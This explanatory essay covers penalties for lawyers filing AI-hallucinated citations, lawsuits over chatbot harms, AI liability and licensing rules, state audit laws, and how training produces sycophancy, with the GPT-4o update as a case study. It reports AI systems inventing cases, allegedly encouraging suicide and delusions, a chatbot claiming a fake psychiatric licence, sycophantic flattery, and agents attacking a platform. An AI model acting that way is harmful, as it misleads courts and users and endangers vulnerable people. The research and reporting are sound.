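In American federal courts, much of the penalty for misleading a judge comes from Rule 11 of the civil procedure rules. Anyone who signs a brief certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal arguments have a basis and its factual claims have or are likely to have evidence behind them. A lawyer can therefore break the rule through carelessness, without knowing that anything she wrote was false. An opponent who wants a penalty must first give her 21 days to withdraw or correct the brief, but a judge can demand an explanation without waiting. The penalty can be a fine, an order to take a course or payment of the opponent's costs, and should be no greater than needed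 to deter her and others from doing the same. Judges can also hold a lawyer in contempt for disobeying an order or obstructing the court, and can fine or jail her for it.

Private facts are much harder to check than law. Suppose a driver tells his lawyer that he was texting when he hit a cyclist, then denies it in court. If the phone records are gone and nobody saw him, only he and his lawyer know that he lied. The other side can't ask her what he said, because the law protects conversations between lawyers and their clients. Whether she fulfills her duty of candor then depends almost entirely on her conscience, and nobody knows how often lawyers in this position comply.

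### Citations to cases that don't exist

The duty of candor is easier to apply to invented citations, since anyone with a good legal database can check whether a case exists. AI tools sometimes hallucinate cases, giving a plausible name, date and quotation for a decision that no court made.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to research his injury claim against an airline and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers defended them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 for filing the fake cases and then defending them. He also made them write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions, according to Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination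 Cases*.

In June 2025, England's High Court ruled on two cases together in *Ayinde*. In one, a barrister acting for a homeless man cited five cases that didn't exist. The court concluded that she had either deliberately included fake citations or used AI and falsely denied it. In the other, a claim for about £89 million against a Qatari bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist. The client had done the research himself with AI and his solicitor had relied on it, so the client was unlikely to complain about the citations. The court held that the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them, partly because she was junior. It referred the lawyers in both cases to their regulators.

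A lawyer who files a chatbot's false citation may not have broken the duty of candor at first, since she didn't know it was false. Rule 11 covers her failure to check. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the State Bar of California has proposed closing this gap in its candor rule by adding a duty to verify citations.

Opposing lawyers can miss fake citations too. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court found that 21 of the 23 quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated, and fined him $10,000. It refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers hadn't noticed the fabrications.

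### Counting the people who got caught

Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, downloaded it on October 12, 2026 and counted the American cases involving lawyers. There were 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026. Another 885 cases, about 59% of the American total, involved people representing themselves.

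The worldwide quarterly count has since started to fall. According to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, the database had 2,334 cases by late November 2026, including 462 from the first quarter of the year, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth so far.

Part of this decline may be an illusion, because many cases reach the database late. The database now holds 1,390 cases from 2026 and 944 from earlier years. On May 17, 2026, it held 1,455 cases in total, so only about 511 were from 2026. Based on the current data, courts had decided roughly 687 cases that year by May 17, assuming an even spread within the second quarter. About a quarter of those cases were therefore missing in May, and the latest figures will probably grow as well.

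England had fewer cases, but they came steadily. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) relays a *Guardian* report of at least 25 cases in 2026 that involved undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a barrister in a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies relied on an invented ruling. Lee's *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) includes suspected as well as confirmed cases, so its total isn't comparable with the *Guardian*'s.

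None of these counts is a rate. Charlotin told Hiltzik in *AI ‘hallucinations’ are a growing problem for the legal profession* (2025), "I can only cover cases where people got caught." The number of cases depends on how many briefs lawyers write with AI, how often those briefs contain a fake, and how often a court notices and mentions it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lawyers use AI for 10,000 briefs, 2% contain a fake and courts catch half of those. The database would gain 100 cases. If use grew to 40,000 briefs, the share with a fake fell to 1% and courts caught three-quarters, the database would gain 300 cases, three times as many, even though each brief was half as likely to contain a fake.

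Courts also receive a huge number of filings. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a Princeton blog post by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, mentions 633,000 civil cases pending in American federal courts in 2025. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many hallucination cases, all things considered. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a proposal to require courts to report all AI-related sanctions. This would improve the count of people who got caught, but estimating the rate of hallucinated citations would require checking every citation in a random sample of filings.

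### Penalties in 2026

Judges treated similar mistakes very differently. In May, a federal judge in Louisiana found seven quotations in a lawyer's filing that were fabricated or misrepresented the decisions they came from. The lawyer's clerk had caught other fake quotations in an earlier draft. The lawyer asked the AI model Claude to fix them, then filed the result without reading it. The judge fined him $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). In September, a federal judge in Massachusetts removed a lawyer from a case over inaccurate and fictitious citations in three filings and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponent's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

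Lawyers' conduct after someone spotted an error often mattered more than the error itself. Vaquill describes two examples from federal appeals courts. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that the penalty would probably have been smaller if she had been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It suggested that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologized when they corrected the brief.

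The largest American penalty involving a lawyer, about $110,000 including costs, came in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The court found that someone had deleted fake cases from a brief but left in the statements about the law they were meant to support, and it called this a coverup. According to Charlotin's entry, the court also permanently dismissed the clients' claims.

Most lawyers who get caught pay much less. Vaquill counted 587 American cases involving lawyers. Only 158 of them (27%) had a recorded payment, with a median of $3,000, and about 20% of the 587 led to a professional sanction.

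### Why penalties did not stop the rise

After *Mata*, the programmer Simon Willison hoped the publicity would warn other lawyers off, but he later called this naive (Willison, 2025). In early 2025, a federal judge in Indiana concluded that smaller penalties had been "insufficient to deter the conduct", yet the number of such cases kept growing for another year.

More people were using AI, so the number of mistakes could grow even if each user became more careful. Many users were also not lawyers. People who represent themselves have no licence to lose, may never have heard of *Mata* and may have no access to a database for checking citations. Judges often treat them leniently. Among 50 entries in Charlotin's database dated December 3 to 15, 2025, 31 involved people representing themselves. Thirteen of those received only a warning or reprimand, and six had no recorded penalty.

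Lawyers have more to lose, but a penalty can't make them check a citation they are confident is real. In KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), Charlotin says AI is "just too good — but not perfect". A tool that is usually right gives its users less reason to check. Specialist tools may inspire even more confidence, but they make mistakes too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% for leading legal research tools.

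Even a low error rate adds up over a whole brief. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), the same research team looked for fabricated citations in court filings and tested how well AI could detect them. They also gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. GPT-5.1 got 6.57% wrong, which was worse than some earlier models. At that rate, a brief with ten citations would have a 49% chance of containing at least one error if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster, so the true chance may be lower.

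Newer models may explain much of the recent fall. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* relays a *Nature* report on an analysis, not yet peer reviewed, that found new models almost never make up academic sources. The Princeton results don't necessarily conflict with this finding, because legal citations may be harder and the free models Princeton tested are older than the latest ones.

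Penalties probably had some effect too, but there is little sign of it in the database. Courts generally punish lawyers more severely than people representing themselves, so if penalties were the main influence, lawyers should account for a shrinking share of cases. They made up about 39% of American cases in 2025, based on the total in Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), and 39% of all American cases by October 2026. But lawyers may have taken up AI faster than people representing themselves, which could have hidden an improvement.

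Invented cases are also the easiest errors to catch. A brief may cite a real case for something the court never decided, and an opponent can discover that only by reading the case. When Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from briefs, GPT-5 with search tools found every invented case and 84% of misrepresented ones, but only 18% of wrong page references. Free databases often lack the official page numbers needed to check these references. A large law firm can look up the numbers in a paid database, but a litigant without a lawyer often can't.

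## Legal liability, licensing and audits for AI

When a lawyer's court filing cites a case that a chatbot invented, the judge can fine the lawyer. This check depends on a professional standing between the AI system and the client. Many people now ask chatbots medical or legal questions directly, and then someone other than a professional has to be held responsible for bad advice.

### The professional, the deployer and the developer

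A doctor who uses an AI tool remains responsible for her patient's care. A malpractice court would ask whether a competent colleague would have relied on the tool as she did, so blaming the software is not in itself a defence.

A company can also be liable for what its chatbot tells customers. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could fly first and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in 2024 and awarded Moffatt about C$650 for negligent misrepresentation.

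Claims against the developer are harder. A negligence claim has the same four elements as one against a doctor, and the breach would be the developer's failure to take reasonable care in designing, testing or warning about the model. Chatbot makers have no settled professional custom to cite in their defense. Even if they develop one, a court could find the whole industry careless, as in the case of the tug *T.J. Hooper*.

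In most American states, an injured user can win a product liability claim without proving that the maker was careless. She can win by showing that a flaw in the design or warnings made the product unreasonably dangerous. She often has to point to a safer design that the maker could have used, such as a chatbot that ends certain conversations and refers the user to a crisis line. In design cases, though, product liability and negligence claims often depend on much the same facts.

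American courts have long disagreed about whether information can be a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters had needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that product liability covered the physical book but not the ideas in it. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that faulty software might resemble the charts. A chatbot's medical advice conveys ideas, as the encyclopedia did, but it is also the output of software.

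Both kinds of claim work best for physical injuries. American courts usually don't let people recover purely financial losses from a product's maker, though a client can sue her lawyer for such losses. Someone whose AI-drafted contract is worthless may therefore have no useful claim against the developer.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after forming an intense attachment to chatbots on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. She sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders and Google. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its output. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech.

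The defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in January 2026. The terms were not immediately available, according to *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026). Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the design was defective or caused the boy's death. Other plaintiffs can use the argument in the 2025 ruling, but the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

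In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 after his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods. Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since introduced parental controls. In its formal answer, OpenAI denied causing his death and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

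More suits have followed, including two over a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT encouraged his delusions. A California state court has consolidated the mother's case with about a dozen others, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In April 2026, a federal judge let the son's estate pursue a separate suit, deciding only that the two cases could run at the same time. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more negligence suits against OpenAI.

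The case closest to medical malpractice comes from a Florida pastor who claims that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. A court would judge a doctor's advice by the standard of care. It could judge a chatbot's advice by what a competent doctor would have said, or ask only whether the developer took reasonable care to prevent bad answers, which is an easier test to pass.

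If the allegations in these cases are true, several of the people harmed kept coming back to the chatbot and were, by ordinary measures of client approval, satisfied users. In the death cases, relatives had to bring the complaints. They knew what had been said only because the chatbot conversations left a written record, and a doctor's conversations with a patient rarely leave one as complete.

### Europe's new product rules

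The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and each member state has to write the rules into its own law.

An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that the defect or link is likely. A company may be liable for a defect that it introduces in a later update. It can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may matter a lot for AI.

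The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial loss. It may not cover bad advice either. In 2021, the EU's highest court considered a newspaper column with instructions to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product under the old directive. The new directive's preamble still excludes information from the definition of a product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is information, and an injured patient could reply that the defect lies in the software that produced it. The patient has the better argument, though it isn't explicit in the directive, because a newspaper doesn't compose a new answer for each reader.

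In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. This might have helped people whose losses the product rules leave out, such as a job applicant rejected by a biased system. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so national law still governs fault-based claims.

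### What a developer can expect to pay

Few injured patients ever make a claim, which keeps the expected penalty for a doctor's fault low. A model differs because it repeats its faults. If people injured by one fault in a chatbot claimed at the 1.53% rate that Localio and colleagues found in New York, and did so independently, 100 injuries would produce at least one claim with a probability of 79%:

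1 − (1 − 0.0153)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.79

The first claimant's lawyers can demand the AI company's test results and conversation logs, and later claimants can build on what those lawyers find. A fault in an AI system is also easier to correct because one update reaches every user, while a disciplinary order affects one doctor, though a bad update spreads just as fast.

Repetition helps much less when each loss is small. Suppose a chatbot's tax advice costs five million people $40 each. The total is $200 million, but few will notice, and no lawyer would take a $40 case. Class actions exist for such losses, but a company's terms of service may require private arbitration and bar joint claims.

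Any penalty falls on the company, not the model, which has no savings or licence to lose. Damages change the model's behaviour only if the company changes the model. Medicine is fairly similar, since insurers pay for most doctors' mistakes. But a company that controls a model's design can respond to a penalty more usefully than a doctor who orders extra scans for fear of being sued.

The company also has to be able to pay. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026 with debts of more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Disney had offered $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property. The chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's summary mentions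 high development costs, so the lawsuits were probably one cause among several.

The company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and a court hearing is scheduled for December 3 and 4. The buyer would generally not inherit the lawsuits, and anyone the company still owed would share the proceeds with its other creditors. The technology could stay in use under a new owner, whereas a doctor who loses her licence has to stop practising. State attorneys general have asked the judge to address privacy and the protection of minors before the company sells its data, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*.

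### Gabriel Weil's case for liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants liability to prevent much larger harms. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that developers know more than regulators about what their systems might do. If developers expect to pay for the harm they cause, they have a reason to use that knowledge, even when no official could have told them which precaution to take. Weil favours strict liability for the distinctive dangers of advanced AI, because a victim claiming negligence must identify something the developer should have done differently.

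No company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, so the threat of damages for one is partly empty. Weil's answer is to collect the money earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a type of failure has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an accident the company can pay for, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $10 million. To make the company bear it, a court would add $1 billion to the award for the smaller accident:

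(0.00001 × $1 trillion) ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion

A court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and if it chose 1 in a million, the extra award would fall to $100 million. American law mostly reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so Weil's plan needs new legislation or unusually bold judges. A small developer could not pay $1 billion. Weil would require developers to carry insurance, but insurers would then have to price the risk, if any were willing to. The plan also would not help if the first serious accident is the catastrophe.

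Others worry that liability would lead developers to withhold useful systems. A developer who pays for every injury but collects only part of the benefit may be too cautious, like a doctor who turns away high-risk patients. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, objects to letting judges and juries set AI policy case by case. In 2025, he proposed letting developers submit to oversight by government-approved private bodies in exchange for protection from lawsuits.

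The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works better than regulation when companies know more about a risk than regulators do, and worse when companies can't pay for the harm or are unlikely to be sued. Advanced AI fits both descriptions, which is a good argument for using both liability and regulation. The malpractice research is another reason not to rely on liability alone, since most studies found no link between more liability and better care. But those studies mainly examined modest legal changes affecting insured doctors, while Weil's proposal would be a drastic change for companies.

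### Licences for software

Requiring a licence could keep an incompetent AI system away from patients before it injures anyone. In a 2025 article in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Eric Bressman and colleagues asked whether it was time to license clinical AI much as states license doctors. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, normally reviews software for a stated use. This approach works better for a program that reads one kind of scan than for one that discusses any symptom.

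A medical exam is weaker evidence about a model than about a person. The model may have seen the questions during training, and it hasn't spent years working on a ward under observation. Each new version is, in effect, a new applicant. But a board could easily re-examine a model every week, whereas boards rarely re-examine doctors.

Utah has tried something close to supervised training. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. The pilot excludes controlled drugs such as opioids. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and Doctronic said it had bought malpractice insurance that covers the system. Even if doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2% (with 95% confidence), or 1,200 serious errors in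 100,000 renewals, so checking would need to continue after the first 250. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would go further and let AI systems qualify as prescribers if the state and the FDA authorized them.

States have moved faster to stop AI systems from passing as licensed professionals. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits AI systems from suggesting that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Illinois banned AI therapy in 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, alleging that one of its chatbots had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and supplied a fake licence number, according to CBS News.

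It is easy to prove that a licence number is false or that a citation is invented. Bad psychiatric advice is much harder to identify, and California's rule against false titles does not stop a chatbot from giving it if nothing implies that a professional is involved.

### A duty of loyalty for chatbots

AI providers currently owe users no fiduciary duty, and some scholars want to create one. The law professor Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that online companies holding people's private information should be "information fiduciaries", forbidden to use that information against those people. Such a duty could prohibit a chatbot from recommending the worse of two annuities because its seller pays a commission.

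Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who may profit when users stay online longer or share more. Doctors also earn money from their patients, but Khan and Pozen think the conflict goes much deeper when a company's whole business depends on it. Their criticism concerned social media and advertising, and it applies less to a chatbot sold by subscription. But a subscription company still gains when users come back, and loyal advice may sometimes be to stop using the product.

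Some of the old rules would also need rewriting. A lawyer can't represent both spouses in a contested divorce, but the same chatbot may be advising both. A strict ban on conflicts of interest would make it impossible to offer a general chatbot, so a workable duty would probably have to require the provider to keep the two conversations separate and favour neither side.

Enforcement could be easier than with human advisers, because a regulator could ask a chatbot the same question thousands of times, with and without a commission at stake, and compare the answers.

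### Three state laws on AI audits

Illinois and California passed laws in 2026 that borrow from financial auditing. Illinois' SB 315 applies to developers of the most computationally demanding models if they and their affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 104-0538*). These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. From January 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they are following it (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

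Two California laws signed on September 9, 2026 regulate AI auditors. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to register. Under *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), the state will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations".

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a developer have to undergo an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | No |
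| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Can the developer pay the auditor? | Yes | Yes, a reasonable fee | Yes, a market fee that doesn't depend on the result |
| What is the penalty? | Up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones | Removal of the auditor from the register and referral to the Attorney General | Suspension or loss of the auditor's designation |

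In each case, the developer can hire and pay its own auditor, the arrangement that produced false pollution reports in Gujarat. The laws try to limit this conflict of interest. In Illinois, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to the software distributor Carahsoft. In California, registered auditors can't review systems they helped build, and people who recently held a relevant job at the developer can't work on its audit.

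California's lawmakers weakened one of these safeguards in AB 1405. An earlier version of the bill barred an auditor from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars people from seeking or accepting such a job only while they work on the audit, so an auditor who hopes for an offer the following month still has a reason to be lenient.

The Illinois penalties are small for the companies that face them. For a company with the minimum revenue of $500 million, the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2% of its annual revenue. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, which gives injured people no new right to sue. A developer might comply anyway to avoid a damaging published report. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

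TechNet, an industry group, complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The objection is fair, and it suggests that two auditors may disagree as often as doctors reviewing the same case. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. But an auditor who checks whether a company has followed its own safety plan can give a clean report on a weak plan, whereas financial auditors apply accounting standards that their client didn't write.

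None of these laws is known to include routine re-inspection of auditors' work like the PCAOB's. Under AB 1405, the state may investigate when somebody reports misconduct. A developer with a lenient auditor is unlikely to complain, so the most useful reports will probably come from the auditor's staff, whom the law protects from retaliation.

Sources disagree on whether Illinois is the first state to require any audit. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer becomes large enough for the state's law to apply, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds no such requirement.

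SB 813 began as something close to Ball's bargain. Under the original bill, set out in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies would have certified AI models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. An injured person could have tried to prove otherwise, but the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), still called this "civil immunity". Under the signed version, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case. American courts treat medical guidelines similarly. The signed version's rule seems better while nobody knows how much an AI audit can detect.

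### A voluntary accord and evaluators on the premises

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that they had agreed to "self-police", with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord applies to these companies in every state and can take effect before 2028. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force, so a company that breaks it risks little beyond bad publicity and the president's displeasure.

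Anthropic had made a more unusual promise earlier that month, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could learn about a dangerous model before its release, whereas courts and financial auditors usually review what has already happened. How useful she is will depend on whether she can choose what to examine, as PCAOB inspectors do, and publish what she finds. She may also come to sympathize with the people she works beside, as Allensworth saw on licensing boards. Since the arrangement is voluntary, the company could end it after an unwelcome report.

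Evaluators can depend on a company even if it pays them no fee. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the research organization METR investigated. The investigation used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, according to an article on the California State Senate's *In The News* page. METR used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack, so the model could have shared some of the faults METR was investigating. There is no sign that either fact softened METR's findings, but another investigator might hesitate to offend a company that supplies its main tool. A central fund like the one in Gujarat could buy computing time for AI evaluators, but neither California law creates one.

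## Checks in the training and testing of AI models

Damages, licences and audits can affect an AI model only if they lead its developer to change it. Training changes the model directly by shifting it towards answers that score well. The score, called the training signal, can be based on users' satisfaction, the correctness of answers or almost anything else a developer can measure.

### From preferences to a training signal

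A chatbot starts as a model that predicts the next word in ordinary text. Its developer then trains it to imitate good answers. In the next stage, people typically see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Training can involve millions of answers, far more than people could compare, so the developer often trains a second model, a "reward model", to predict their choices. The reward model scores each answer, and a standard formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

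chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If people prefer answer A to answer B three times out of four, A should score about 1.1 points higher. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. The formula doesn't account for why people prefer an answer, so one they liked because it agreed with them is credited the same way as one they liked because it was right.

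The people who compare answers are often paid workers following the developer's instructions, so they are partly an outside check. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, by contrast, record whether users approve, and users are the closest thing a chatbot has to clients.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

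OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong. OpenAI trains its models on several signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they follow its written principles and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

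Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy. It sided with the users and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check on this update because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. OpenAI's trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, and a model that has learned to win thumbs-up will do well in a trial that counts them. The expert testers, who judged the model differently, noticed something odd but couldn't stop the release. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over it even when users are happy.

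This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs signal from those of the other changes. Still, the company had little to gain from admitting that it overruled its testers.

### Measuring sycophancy since then

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

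Other results are more encouraging. The Bulgarian broadcaster БНТ's *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим* describes a German test of 192 questions in which someone recounts their manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour and asks for reassurance. The chatbots objected in nine cases out of ten, though some were more agreeable in morally grey areas. The models were at least a year old, so the test doesn't show how current ones behave. Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* reports a Stanford analysis of known weaknesses in language models, which found that nearly half had disappeared but that sycophancy had grown.

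Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, but many tests ignore this. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised such agreement by about 7 percentage points. A chatbot that remembers its regular users may therefore flatter them more.

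In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested whether users mind when a model favors agreement over accuracy. They ran GPT-5.4-mini in four versions: one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy first, and two told to be agreeable to different degrees. When a simulated user kept pushing a different answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the one with no special instructions 59.6%, and the most agreeable one 8.7%.

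About 400 people then each used one of the four versions to discuss a few policy questions or get feedback on emails. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. But they didn't rate the agreeable versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, so in this study users penalized bluntness but didn't reward extra flattery. The accurate version did much better on factual questions, but participants discussed only opinions and emails, and the quality of their final emails didn't differ significantly. Like patients rating a surgeon's manner, they had little chance to see the benefit of accuracy.

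### How much human approval is to blame

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also examined three large collections of human choices between pairs of answers. The two answers were often equally agreeable, but when they differed, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in two of the collections and 52% in the third. In the formula above, 59% corresponds to a lead of only 0.36 points. This small lead can still matter if training keeps pushing towards agreeable answers, but the preference for them was often strongest when the user was right.

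The table covers cases in which the user made an invalid claim about morals or other people. A positive gap means that the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than the reverse.

| Who chose | Collection | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public using an open website | Chatbot Arena | +23.4 points |
| Paid workers asked to imagine they were the user | HH-RLHF | +3.4 points |
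| Annotators from five countries in a study of diverse values | Community Alignment | −2.3 points |

The voters on the open website were the most like clients, and they favoured flattery most. The three collections also contain different questions and answers, so differences between the people choosing can't explain all of the gaps.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training to find out when models become sycophantic. The next table averages their results across the three models.

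| Sycophantic behaviour | After learning to predict text | After imitating good answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validating the user or avoiding criticism in personal matters | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. This is good evidence that removing approval from training would still leave a model sycophantic, because models also learn sycophancy by imitating text and example answers.

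It is weaker evidence about human approval, because the preference data for these three models came largely from other AI models. Unlike GPT-4o, none of the three learned from the clicks of hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's explanation of its update could be right even if preference training usually does little harm.

In OLMo 3, one of the three models, agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% after preference training to 94% in the final version, which had been further trained on tasks with checkable answers. Such training can improve a model's mathematics without making it more likely to disagree with users.

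### Tests with checkable answers

In programming and mathematics, a developer can often check an answer without asking whether anyone likes it. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. The model reads a description of each problem and changes the code. A program then runs tests the model hasn't seen, and the model passes if the changed code passes all of them.

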